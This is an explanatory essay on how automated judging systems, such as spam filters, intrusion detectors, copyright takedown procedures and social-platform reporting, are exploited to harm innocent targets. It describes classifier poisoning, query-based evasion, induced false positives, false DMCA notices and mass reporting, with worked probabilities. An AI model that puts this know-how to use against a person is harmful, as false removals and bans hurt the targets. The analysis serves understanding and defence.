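# How automated enforcement systems are turned against innocent targets, and how any judging system can be studied and exploited

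## How automated judges decide, and the two ways to exploit them

Email providers, banks, social platforms and network operators use software to decide which messages to deliver, which payments to stop and whose accounts to close. This software is meant to protect people from spam, fraud and intrusion, but attackers can turn it against innocent people. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a hypothetical company whose network runs an intrusion prevention system, a program that watches incoming traffic and blocks any computer that appears to send attacks. An attacker sends hostile traffic that carries a harmless computer's address as its source, and the program, working as designed, blocks the harmless computer.

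The FBI defines swatting as making hoax emergency reports to draw a large police response to an unsuspecting victim. It doesn't require a computer to judge anything, because dispatchers start by assuming that every call is legitimate, as Trey Forgety of the National Emergency Number Association told Bookman (2013). In *Baytown couple traumatized from second swatting incident this year*, Wallace (2026) reported on a Texas couple whose video shows armed officers trying to kick down their door.

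An automated judge is any system that turns evidence into a decision about a person, account, file or message with little or no human review. The target is the innocent party an attacker wants the judge to punish.

### From evidence to action

Most automated decisions follow the same steps. The judge receives evidence, such as the words of an email, a user's complaint or the source address of some traffic, and applies a rule to it or computes a score. If the score or number of signals crosses a threshold, the judge takes an action, such as a deletion, a block or a freeze on a balance. An appeal may follow.

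SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter that Barreno and colleagues studied, uses past mail to estimate, for each word, roughly how probable it is that a message containing that word is spam. It combines the word scores of a new message into one score, assuming they are independent, and compares the result with two thresholds. A message that scores above the upper threshold is labeled spam, one below the lower threshold is labeled "ham" (legitimate mail), and one in between is labeled unsure. In practice, most systems only distinguish between mail that the user will see and mail that the user will not.

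Outsiders supply much of the evidence in such a chain, and the judge often has no good way to verify who sent it. Penalties also tend to take effect before an appeal is decided, so a target bears the penalty for as long as the appeal takes.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a decision against something harmless, and a false negative is a failure to act against something harmful. Avoiding both at once is difficult, but avoiding only one is trivial, as the lecture slides in UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* hint. A detector can catch every attack by flagging everything, or avoid flagging honest users by flagging nothing.

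The judge flags an item when its score *s* is at or above a threshold *t*. It catches a share P(*s* ≥ *t* | harmful) of harmful items and wrongly flags a share P(*s* ≥ *t* | harmless) of harmless ones. Raising *t* can never increase either share, and in practice it lowers both, so fewer innocent people suffer but more harm gets through. Only a score that separates the two groups better can catch more harmful items while flagging fewer harmless ones.

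Meta tried this on a very large scale. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's content filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything. He described a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts, as quoted in Truth on the Market's *Meta's announcement the return of online free speech* (2025). Meta later reported that it had halved its mistakes, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent at the end of 2024 to 0.09 percent in the first quarter of 2025.

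Those figures are consistent with the trade-off but don't isolate its effect. Meta attributed the rise partly to its effort to reduce mistakes and partly to users sharing more violating content. Meta had also changed more than the threshold. In the announcement, quoted at greater length in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*, Zuckerberg limited the filters to illegal and high-severity violations and said Meta would wait for someone to report lesser ones. That change gives more weight to user reports, a kind of evidence that an attacker can supply.

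### What a flag is worth

How much a flag proves depends on how rare violations are. Take a platform where 1 percent of items break the rules, and a judge that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 items, 100 are violations, and the judge flags 95 of them. It also flags 2 percent of the 9,900 harmless items, which makes 198. Of the 293 flagged items only 95 are real violations, or about 32 percent. With V for a violation and F for a flag:

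P(V | F) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.32

So a judge that catches 95 percent of violations is wrong roughly two times in three when it acts. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is the share of violations among all items.

A stricter threshold makes flags more reliable, but the judge misses more violations. Suppose it catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other items. Then 80 of roughly 130 flagged items are real violations, about 62 percent, but the judge misses 20 violations instead of 5. Flags become less reliable when violations are rarer. If only one item in a thousand breaks the rules, fewer than one in twenty of the original judge's flags are correct.

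*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that, on reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. Course slides from UBC (2012) list the numbers as a million audit records a day, one or two intrusions, ten records per intrusion and a single security officer. With two intrusions, 20 of the records are hostile. A false-positive rate of 2 percent would give the officer about 20,000 false alarms a day. For at least half of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every hostile record could flag no more than one in 50,000 harmless ones.

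The same errors can look negligible or serious depending on the denominator. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, an aggregator's summary of Meta's report for the third quarter of 2025, puts wrongful removals at under 0.1 percent of all content. It also puts them at roughly one in ten removals, and at more than 36.5 million on Facebook that quarter. The one-in-ten figure is the relevant one for a user whose post was removed. All of these figures are Meta's measurements of its own mistakes.

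### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

All of these calculations assume stationarity, meaning that later inputs resemble the sample on which engineers measured the judge's error rates. If they don't, those rates no longer hold. Attackers can easily break this assumption if they control some of the training examples or some of the later inputs, and Barreno and colleagues regard coping with that as the central problem of secure machine learning.

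The 2 percent false positive rate is an average over harmless items that nobody designed to be flagged. The judge will flag some harmless items every time it sees them, and attackers who can find or make such an item have no reason to send anything else. If they add 1,000 of these to the original 10,000, the number of flags rises from 293 to 1,293 and the share of real violations among them falls from 32 percent to about 7. To hurt one target, they may need only one item. That target is then almost certain to be falsely flagged, while the operator's overall error rate hardly changes.

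The 95 percent fails in a similar way, because attackers will look for a version of their harmful message that the judge misses. If each version had an independent 5 percent chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one of a hundred would succeed is above 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and an operator may notice a hundred of them from one sender. However, attackers can learn from each refusal, so they don't have to guess blindly.

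*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to get past a classifier whose workings the attacker cannot see. In some of these attacks, the classifier returns a confidence score, which shows the attacker whether a change to the input has helped. In others, the attacker sees only the final verdict and must search for the point where it flips.

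Outside the laboratory the methods look cruder. The same taxonomy cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain, they found 100 that attackers had altered to mislead it, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. Vassilev and colleagues also describe ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state workforce agencies used to verify identities. In the second half of 2020 it detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, a count that excludes any it missed. Some used masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man wearing various wigs had got ID.me to accept fake driver's licences as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

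### The 2010 taxonomy

Barreno, Nelson, Joseph and Tygar classified attacks on learning systems along three independent axes, which yield at least eight classes of attack. The first, influence, is whether the attacker alters the examples the judge learns from (a causative attack) or exploits errors the trained judge already makes (an exploratory attack). The second, security violation, is the kind of error the attacker wants. An integrity attack gets something harmful through, while an availability attack denies service to legitimate users, usually through false positives. The third, specificity, ranges from a targeted attack on one message or party to an indiscriminate attack on a broad class. The examples in the table all concern a spam filter, and each has a targeted and an indiscriminate version.

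| | Lets harm through (integrity) | Blocks the harmless (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the training (causative) | Send innocuous mail built from the words of a coming spam campaign, so that the filter learns to accept them | Send spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to reject normal mail |
| Attack on the trained judge (exploratory) | Disguise or replace the words that mark a message as spam | Send spam under the target's address, so that bounces and angry replies bury the target's real mail |

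Evasion, which belongs in the exploratory integrity cell, means shaping harmful behaviour so that the judge passes it. It often goes together with probing, which means submitting inputs to a judge to learn its rule from its answers. Attackers who already know enough about the training data and the algorithm can skip the probing. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) assumes attackers have this knowledge, citing the cryptographers' principle that security must not depend on keeping a mechanism secret. Honest people also adapt to judges, a subject covered by strategic classification (the study of people who adjust to a known rule) and Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure).

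The causative row consists of poisoning, which means corrupting the examples a judge learns from. An attacker can succeed by corrupting a small share of the data. Barreno and colleagues describe a 1993 proof of this by Kearns and Li, which uses a standard mathematical model of learning. If a learner must keep its error rate to at most ε, an attacker who controls a fraction β of the training examples can in general defeat it once β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For a permitted error rate of 5 percent, the threshold is a little under 4.8 percent of the examples.

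An induced false positive is a false positive that an attacker causes on purpose, to harm a target or disable a service. Poisoning is one way to do this. Chung and Mok described such an attack on Autograph, a system that automatically generated rules for blocking computer worms. Autograph identified machines that behaved as if infected and derived blocking rules from the traffic they sent. A machine under the attacker's control scans the network until Autograph treats it as infected, then sends traffic that imitates ordinary requests to a chosen resource. Autograph then generates rules that block such requests, and legitimate users lose access. The motive may be commercial, as in Barreno and colleagues' hypothetical example of a merchant who wants sales traffic to a competitor's web store blocked as intrusions.

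Evasion and induced false positives rely on the same knowledge. Attackers who know which features push a score over the threshold can remove them from their own material or plant them in someone else's.

The meanings of "integrity" and "availability" have shifted since 2010. Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity violation" for any attack that makes a system produce the prediction the attacker wants, and "availability" for attacks that disrupt other people's timely and reliable access to the system. A forged complaint that closes one person's account could therefore be an availability attack in the older scheme and an integrity violation in the newer one.

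Machine learning researchers long paid little attention to exploratory availability attacks, the class that includes most false positives attackers induce without poisoning the training data. Barreno and colleagues found few such attacks against learning components, and suspected that anyone who wants to deny service but can't control the training has easier ways to do it. Their own spam example hardly involves a misjudgment, because the replies that flood the target's inbox are not spam and the filter is right to admit them. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) still described such attacks as possible in some applications but "not currently considered to be of interest".

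That assessment concerned classifiers that learn from data. Many automated judges act on a complaint or a source address, so an attacker can supply the incriminating evidence directly, without having to outwit a statistical model. The 2010 framework also has only two players, an attacker and a defender, and for simplicity it treats each loss to the defender as a similar gain for the attacker. It leaves out third parties, such as a wrongly blocked merchant. When most of the loss from a false positive falls on a third party, the operator has less reason to prevent it than the framework's defender does. Attackers can exploit this weaker incentive by sending a service a false copyright notice to get somebody else's work removed.

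## False copyright notices and the newer removal laws

In the United States, a copyright complaint can take someone's work off a website or out of a search engine before any court has looked at it. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, sets out the procedure, a form of notice and takedown, in which a complaint obliges or induces a service to remove material. Google explained the reasoning behind it in its *Complaint* (2023) against two men it accused of abusing the procedure. A service usually can't tell whether its users have a licence for what they post, so Congress put the burden on the complainant, who is better placed to know.

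### How section 512 works

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* lists what a notice must contain:

- the signature of the copyright owner or an authorised agent
- the name or description of the copyrighted work
- the location of the material that the sender wants removed
- the sender's contact details
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner, the owner's agent nor the law allows this use
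- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner

The oath covers only the sender's authority to act for the copyright owner. The sender also states a good-faith belief that the material infringes, but not under oath. Senders don't need a lawyer or a registered copyright.

A service that receives a complete notice must remove the material "expeditiously" to be sure of keeping its safe harbour, which protects it from paying damages for its users' infringements. The statute sets no deadline in hours, but Google reports an average of about six hours for Search requests sent through its web form. A service can refuse, and a copyright owner who sued would still have to prove infringement, but few companies want to fight that case over a stranger's upload. Removing harmless material carries much less legal risk, so a cautious company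 will remove material when in doubt. The Copyright Office explains that a service isn't liable for a removal in good faith, even if the material turns out not to infringe, as long as it promptly tells the user and follows the rules on replies.

An attacker who sends enough false notices may get a target's whole account closed, not just single items removed. To keep their safe harbour, services must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The Copyright Office counts users who have repeatedly had material taken down as repeat infringers, even if no court has found that they infringed.

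A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, a formal request to restore the material. The user must identify the material and state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the service removed it by mistake or misidentification. This oath covers the substance of the dispute, so the user swears to more than the complainant did. The user must also give a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The service sends the complainant a copy, so an anonymous critic must either leave the material offline or reveal a home address to someone who may have sent the notice to learn it.

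After receiving a valid counter-notice, the service must wait at least ten business days and restore the material within fourteen, unless the complainant reports filing a lawsuit. So a notice that takes effect in six hours can keep a page offline for two to three weeks, even if its owner replies the same day. Many owners won't reply that quickly. Google says it is extremely difficult to notify the owners of websites it removes from Search, because it often doesn't know who they are. It notifies those who have registered with its Search Console, a tool for website owners, and sends copies of qualifying requests to Lumen, a public database. Other owners may learn of the removal only when their traffic falls.

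### The penalty for lying

Under Section 512(f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the resulting damages, costs and lawyers' fees. Both the user and the service can sue. The same rule applies to false statements in a counter-notice.

The word "knowingly" makes it hard to hold senders of false notices liable. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a dispute over a home video of a child dancing to a Prince song, a federal appeals court held that senders must consider whether the material is fair use before they complain. Fair use permits some unlicensed uses, such as criticism and news reporting. But the court also held that a sincere belief that the use is not fair protects the sender, even if that belief is unreasonable. Plaintiffs therefore have to prove what the sender actually believed. They also have to show that the service relied on the false statement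 and that the removal injured them.

Some targets of false takedown notices have won damages in court. The law firm Finnegan describes one such case, brought by Automattic, the company that runs WordPress.com, and a blogger named Hotham after an organisation called Straight Pride sent a takedown notice against a post in which Hotham quoted its own statement. In the *Second Report and Recommendation for Damages, Fees, and Costs*, a magistrate judge in California considered how much Han Xian Du owed the California Beach Company for false notices to Facebook, Instagram and Amazon. In both cases the plaintiffs sought judgment by default because the defendant didn't contest the claim. A newer suit, begun with the *Underwood v Coallier Complaint* (2025), concerns a man in Manitoba who sent a takedown notice against Underwood and claimed a 5 percent royalty on all Shakespeare performances.

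Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) says that section 512(f) has "no real teeth". The cases above suggest a slightly different problem: judges do apply the section, but a target has to find the sender, pay for a federal lawsuit and then collect from someone who may live abroad. Large companies can afford to try, and Google sued in November 2023.

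### Google v. Nguyen

Google sued Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, whom it believed to live in Vietnam, and up to 20 unnamed associates. According to its complaint, they created at least 65 Google accounts and used them to send thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. Google suspected that further notices against more than half a million other addresses were also false. The defendants appeared to be connected with websites that sold printed T-shirts, and most of the notices Google described targeted rival shops.

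The method required little skill. Anyone with a Google account can fill in the company's copyright form, tick boxes next to the legal statements and type a name as a signature. Google alleged that the defendants gave false names throughout. They claimed at various times to represent Amazon, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and several sports teams. One notice, supposedly on behalf of Musk, concerned a T-shirt with the words "Pharmacy Technician". They sometimes entered "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" as the company name, and sometimes linked to unrelated pages as proof of the original work.

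Google says it reviews such requests with both human checks and automation. Nonsense in the company field should have been easy to catch, so its presence suggests that Google mostly checked whether the fields were filled in. Google's lawyers came close to saying this when they wrote that a false notice containing all the elements in the statute "likely will trigger removal". An automated judge of this kind treats a complete form as evidence, and an attacker can produce as many complete forms as he likes.

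The complaint is inconsistent about how many of the targeted URLs Google removed. In the account of the facts, Google's system removed "a significant number" of them for a time. In the legal claim, Google delisted the targeted URLs, "impacting more than 117,000 web pages". The first version is safer to rely on, since Google presumably refused some of the notices.

Between August and December 2022, the defendants targeted more than 35,000 URLs of a single company that spent tens of millions of dollars a year on Google's search advertisements. The company's traffic fell during the holiday season. Google estimated that the company and its sellers lost over $5 million in revenue, and that Google itself lost between $2 million and $3 million. These are a plaintiff's estimates, but they help to explain why this case reached court. Google would have lost almost nothing if the same kind of removal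 had hit a small shop that bought no advertisements.

The defendants never answered, although TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* reports that Google summoned them through their Gmail accounts and by text message. A magistrate judge rejected Google's first request for a default judgment but recommended granting the second. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California adopted that recommendation on 27 September 2024. When a defendant defaults, US courts generally take the plaintiff's allegations as true, apart from the amount of damages, so Google's evidence was never tested against a defence.

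The judgment permanently bars the two men, and anyone acting with them, from sending Google takedown requests based on false claims of copyright ownership. They also may not open Google accounts, promote their websites through Google products, use those products to harm third parties, or help anyone else do these things. Google asked for damages in its complaint but ultimately sought none. TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers* quotes Google's argument that it would have no legal recourse without a judgment.

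An injunction against absent defendants has some uses. The court kept jurisdiction, so Google can return to it without starting a new case, and a breach would be contempt of court. That matters if either man ever has money or business in the United States. But most of the order forbids things that the law or Google's terms already prohibited, and Google can enforce it only if it recognises the senders, who allegedly used dozens of accounts and false names the first time. Google also accepts notices by post and email, which don't require a Google account. TorrentFreak doubted that the order would have much effect on other scammers, and that seems right.

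### Billions of notices

When Google filed its complaint, it said it received requests to remove more than 600 million URLs a year. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, which draws on Google's published data, puts the number for 2025 at over five billion. Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers, alone reported more than 3.2 billion of them.

According to TorrentFreak, Google removed roughly 54 percent of the reported URLs from its results, and roughly 35 percent weren't in its index. About 8 percent were duplicates of earlier reports, and Google took no action on about 3 percent. Google confirms that it processes notices against pages it hasn't indexed, to keep them from appearing later. This is sensible against pirates who keep moving to new addresses, but a false notice could also keep out a new page before anyone has found it through Google, and its owner would have no drop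 in traffic to notice.

Google says its teams carefully review valid notices for incompleteness and other problems. TorrentFreak thinks an algorithm probably approves most removals unless something is clearly wrong. The number of URLs makes TorrentFreak's account more plausible, since spending ten seconds on each of five billion would occupy nearly 7,000 people full time for a year. Reviewers can save time by judging all the URLs in a notice together, but then they aren't examining the individual pages.

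Google does catch some bad requests. Its examples include a British driving school that tried to remove a competitor's homepage because both sites had an alphabetical list of towns, and a woman who claimed copyright in her own name to hide court records. TorrentFreak observes that Google is good at spotting errors when the targeted site is well known, such as Wikipedia or the *New York Times*. The same false notice is therefore more dangerous to an unknown T-shirt shop.

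Microsoft's search engine, Bing, refuses an even smaller share of requests. Microsoft's *Copyright removal requests* reports that Bing received requests to remove about 255 million URLs in the first half of 2026 and accepted 99.71 percent. The figures include only requests that met the formal requirements. Such a high acceptance rate could mean that nearly all senders were honest, or that nobody checked the requests.

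Senders can now automate the writing of notices too. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes large volumes of AI-generated notices from a monitoring firm called Enforcity. In the second half of 2025, Automattic processed 838 Enforcity reports that it couldn't act on, many of them about material it didn't host. It suspects that clients pay such firms per report, valid or not. If so, the firm gains nothing from hurting anyone in particular, and these reports aren't induced false positives. They still leave reviewers less time to catch notices that do have a victim.

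### What restricted access does

YouTube offers several ways to report copyright infringement, and they differ in who may use them. Anyone can fill in its public web form. The Copyright Match Tool finds copies of a creator's videos, and YouTube has limited it to members of its Partner Program and users with a short history of takedown requests. Content ID, the most powerful of these, is for approved rightsholders, who supply reference files. The system compares uploads with those files and automatically makes a claim when it finds a match. The rightsholder can then have the video blocked or take its advertising revenue.

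TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, quoting YouTube's report for that year, puts the number of Content ID claims at 2,502,941,368, 14 percent more than in 2024. Only 7,626 rightsholders had access to Content ID, and the 4,454 who used it accounted for 99.48 percent of all copyright actions on the site, averaging more than half a million claims each. The public form was used by 295,531 rightsholders.

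In 2025, YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6 percent of removal requests through the public form to be likely false claims of ownership. That was more than ten times the rate across its other removal tools. YouTube's own report for the second half of 2023 has nearly identical findings and breaks them down by tool:

| Removal tool, July–December 2023 | Access | Requests judged abusive | Removals that drew a counter-notice |
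|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone | 6.17% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Limited | 0.96% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | Limited | 0.00% | 1.5% |

The tenfold difference is an average over the restricted tools. The public form's rate was a little over six times that of the Copyright Match Tool alone.

Restricting access must prevent some abuse, because an approved company has something to lose and YouTube knows who it is. But the tools also attract different users. A film studio with a copyright department was unlikely to impersonate a celebrity in the first place, and an impersonator denied a restricted tool can still use the public form. The figures don't show how much each effect contributes. YouTube also can't easily close the public form, because the safe harbour depends on accepting notices from any copyright owner.

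Restricting access hurts honest people with few resources. An independent musician who can't get Content ID has to find copies by other means and report them through the form, where reviewers are more suspicious. The Copyright Match Tool reduces this problem because small rightsholders can qualify by building up a record of valid requests, although an attacker could presumably qualify the same way.

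Large rightsholders also make mistakes, and automation multiplies them. YouTube reports that a bad notice on the web form affects one video or a handful, while a bad reference file can affect thousands. In its best-known example, a news channel uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as a reference file. The system then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own. Such mistakes can happen without any intent to harm, so they would not count as abuse.

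### How far to trust the 6 percent

YouTube's published abuse rate counts only the abusive requests it caught. Its report sorts requests by outcome, so a false notice that fooled the reviewers is counted among the 86.3 percent of web-form requests that led to a removal. If one in fifty of those removals had rested on a deliberately false claim, the true rate of abuse in late 2023 would have been about 7.9 percent instead of the published 6.17 percent.

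The rate could also be too high. Reviewers infer intent from a form, and YouTube describes what they find as a "likely" false assertion. A photographer who works under a pseudonym and can't document ownership may look much like an impersonator. YouTube puts honest mistakes and incomplete requests in a separate category, which made up 6.48 percent, and moving the line between that category and abuse would change the abuse rate a lot. YouTube also counts videos, so one abuser who reports a thousand of them raises the rate as much as a thousand people who report one each.

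YouTube also has an interest in how these numbers look, because a high rate of abuse on the open form supports its policy of keeping Content ID restricted. When YouTube published its first such report, on the first half of 2021, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the data but objected to the "spin". EFF pointed out that YouTube has plenty of incentives to avoid angering the big studios and music labels.

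Replies from accused users offer a second measure, though a poor one. In 2025, uploaders disputed 12.8 million Content ID claims, only 0.51 percent of the total, and won about 67 percent of those disputes. The low dispute rate might mean that the claims are accurate, or that uploaders don't understand the process or are afraid of making things worse. The win rate is ambiguous too, because YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days.

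When an uploader contests a removal, YouTube reviews the counter-notice before deciding whether to forward it to the complainant. In late 2023, it forwarded 21.4 percent of these counter-notices and rejected 75.8 percent, while granting 86.3 percent of the removal requests made through its public form. Many of the rejected counter-notices were probably hopeless; YouTube gives the example of a user who thought that crediting the copyright owner was enough. Even so, a false removal request faces an easier test than a valid counter-notice. Counter-notices that YouTube forwards usually succeed, since fewer than 1 percent led to a lawsuit.

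Outsiders can check little of this. TorrentFreak has complained about delays in Google's takedown data and redactions that hide which sites a notice concerns. One notice sent on Netflix's behalf had part of Netflix's own web address blacked out. Lumen told TorrentFreak that it hadn't made the redactions, which suggests that Google did.

### Two newer laws

For years, people whose intimate pictures were posted without their consent used copyright notices as a makeshift way to get them removed. These notices work only for the copyright owner, who is usually the person who took the picture. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to publish such images, including realistic AI-generated ones, and created a separate removal procedure.

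Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts or that person's representative. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. Inside Privacy explains that the duty covers public websites and apps that mainly offer user-generated content, and those that regularly carry nonconsensual intimate images. It doesn't cover email or broadband providers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, has warned of civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

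A request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. The statement should include any relevant information that would help the platform judge the request, but it doesn't have to be sworn. The removal provisions don't require the platform to tell the person who posted the image, and they contain no counter-notice process and no penalty for a false request.

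The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers every kind of illegal content, from counterfeit goods to defamation. Article 16 lets anyone notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal. The notice must explain why they consider it illegal and state their good-faith belief that the notice is accurate and complete. A notice puts the service at legal risk only if a careful company could tell that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination, so the service has some room to leave doubtful material up.

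The EU law also gives the target more protection. Article 17 requires the service to explain a removal to the affected user, if it has contact details, and to disclose any use of automation in the decision. Under Article 20, platforms must let users appeal for free for at least six months, and they can't use software alone to decide those appeals. Users can then go to a certified dispute body, whose decisions aren't binding, or to court. Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. Small companies are generally exempt from the duties on appeals and misuse.

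| | US copyright law (section 512) | US Take It Down Act | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Copyright owner or agent | Person in the image or an authorised representative | Anyone |
| What the sender must swear | Authority to act for the owner | Nothing; a signed good-faith statement is enough | Nothing; a good-faith statement is enough |
| Deadline for removal | "Expeditiously", with no fixed number of hours | 48 hours | None fixed; a timely and careful decision |
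| Notice to the target | Promptly after removal | Not required | Reasons for the decision, if contact details are known |
| Right of reply | Counter-notice; return after 10–14 business days unless the sender sues | None | Internal appeal, then a dispute body or court |
| Sanction for false complaints | Damages for knowing misrepresentation; perjury for false authority | None in the removal provisions | Suspension of frequent abusers' notices |

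Better safeguards haven't stopped people from trying to use the European rules against lawful speech. Automattic reports that lawyers and private individuals have cited both the Digital Services Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to demand that allegedly defamatory posts be removed. Defamation depends on facts and context that a hosting company rarely knows. Automattic says it routinely resists demands that threaten free expression and tells users about complaints unless the law forbids it. A company less willing to argue could delete the post and leave its author to appeal.

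### Fast removal and false requests

The argument for a short deadline is strong because other people can copy an intimate image within minutes, and each copy makes the harm harder to undo. If a platform had to hear the poster's side first, the image would stay up longer. C.A. Goldberg's *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*, a law firm's guide, calls the law "a long overdue win", though it also notes open questions about enforcement and reliability. An oath or an identity check might deter some false requests, but it might also deter frightened or ashamed victims.

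The case can be put in terms of the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability that a request is genuine, *M* the harm of leaving up a genuine victim's image, and *W* the harm of removing a lawful one. Removal does less expected harm than leaving the image up when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If leaving a real victim's image up is nine times as harmful as removing a lawful one, the platform should act on any request with more than a 10 percent chance of being genuine. Many people would put the ratio higher than nine, which would lower that threshold further.

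Critics worry about how platforms will handle doubtful requests. Before the law passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people would use it to remove lawful speech. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image-based abuse and supported making it a crime, also considered the removal procedure open to misuse. The penalties support both objections. Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 1 percent chance of being genuine, and the penalty for refusing a genuine request is the full $53,088. Refusing would carry an expected penalty of about $531, while removing the post would lose the platform only what the post earns, which for most posts is far less. The platform therefore has a reason to comply even when the chance that a request is genuine is well below the 10 percent threshold in the example above.

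Some details of the law reduce the danger. The penalty is a maximum, the duty applies only to valid requests, and a platform commits an offence only if it fails to comply reasonably. The protection for mistaken removals covers those made in good faith and based on facts that make unlawful publication apparent, so a platform that never looks at the images may not qualify. The law also covers a narrower range of material than copyright does. A reviewer can see that a political article or a photograph of a T-shirt isn't an intimate image, whereas almost any text or picture could infringe someone's copyright. Consent is harder to judge from an image, which makes adult performers who publish their own work obvious targets, because their images are intimate and a stranger can pretend to be the performer or her agent.

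Such a mistake could also spread to other platforms. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC advises platforms to consider hashing, which computes a short code from an image so that software can recognise it if someone uploads it again. The agency recommends sharing these codes, where appropriate, with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and with StopNCII.org, which help platforms block known images so that victims don't have to report the same picture repeatedly. But if a platform shared the code of an image it had removed on a false request, other platforms might block the image too, and the law gives the image's owner no procedure for undoing that.

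Fast removal is compatible with a later right of reply. A platform could remove an image within 48 hours, tell the poster, and then hear an appeal while the image stayed down. It would have to conceal the victim's identity. Copyright services send the complainant a full copy of a counter-notice, but sending the poster a full copy of the victim's complaint could expose her to retaliation. Congress didn't require platforms to offer such an appeal or prohibit them from doing so.

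Punishing false complaints is harder, because each of these laws depends on knowing who sent the complaints. A victim of a false copyright notice can sue the sender only if she can find them. A European platform can suspend a frequent abuser only if it can tell that the complaints come from the same person, and the men in Google's case allegedly spread theirs over at least 65 accounts.

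## Mass reporting on social platforms

Reporting a post on a social platform takes only an account and a few taps, whereas a copyright notice requires a name and a legal statement, even if both are false. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines mass reporting as a coordinated effort to abuse its reporting systems to get accounts or posts incorrectly removed, typically to silence people. This definition excludes people who coordinate to report a real violation, such as a death threat. Mass reporting can involve a large group or one person using a script and several accounts.

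### The path of a report

Platforms publish little about what happens after a user reports something. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which a user flags content and fills in a form, and then human moderators or automated tools review the content. On a large platform, the full process can have six steps, and the number of reports could matter at any of them.

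| Step | What the platform does | How the number of reports could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Report form | Records a category, such as nudity or hate speech | A script can send hundreds of reports, though the platform may merge duplicates |
| Triage | Software closes the report, forwards it or acts on it | The count may cross a threshold for automatic action |
| Ranking | Software orders the queue for review | Many reports may move a post up the queue |
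| Decision | A person or a model compares the post with the rules | Each new review is another chance of a mistake, and a reviewer who sees the count may treat it as evidence |
| Strike | The platform records a violation against the account | Reports against many posts can produce several strikes |
| Ban | The platform closes an account with too many strikes | Strikes from unrelated mistakes add up |

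Signal, an encrypted messaging app, openly relies on the number of reports against an account because its operator can't read users' messages. After several reports, it asks the account holder to prove that they are human. An attacker can easily trigger this check, but it is only a minor inconvenience for the target.

Volume can hurt a target even if the platform never counts reports. Suppose moderators judge each reported post on its own and wrongly remove 2 percent of the harmless ones, and the platform closes an account after three removals. If attackers report *n* harmless posts by the same person, once each, the chance of at least three removals is

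1 − 0.98ⁿ − *n*(0.02)(0.98ⁿ⁻¹) − [*n*(*n* − 1)/2](0.02²)(0.98ⁿ⁻²)

This comes to about 32 percent for 100 posts and about 76 percent for 200 posts, assuming that mistakes are independent and strikes never expire. Each post in this example received at most one report, and moderators were no harsher on this person than on anyone else.

### Bans for sale

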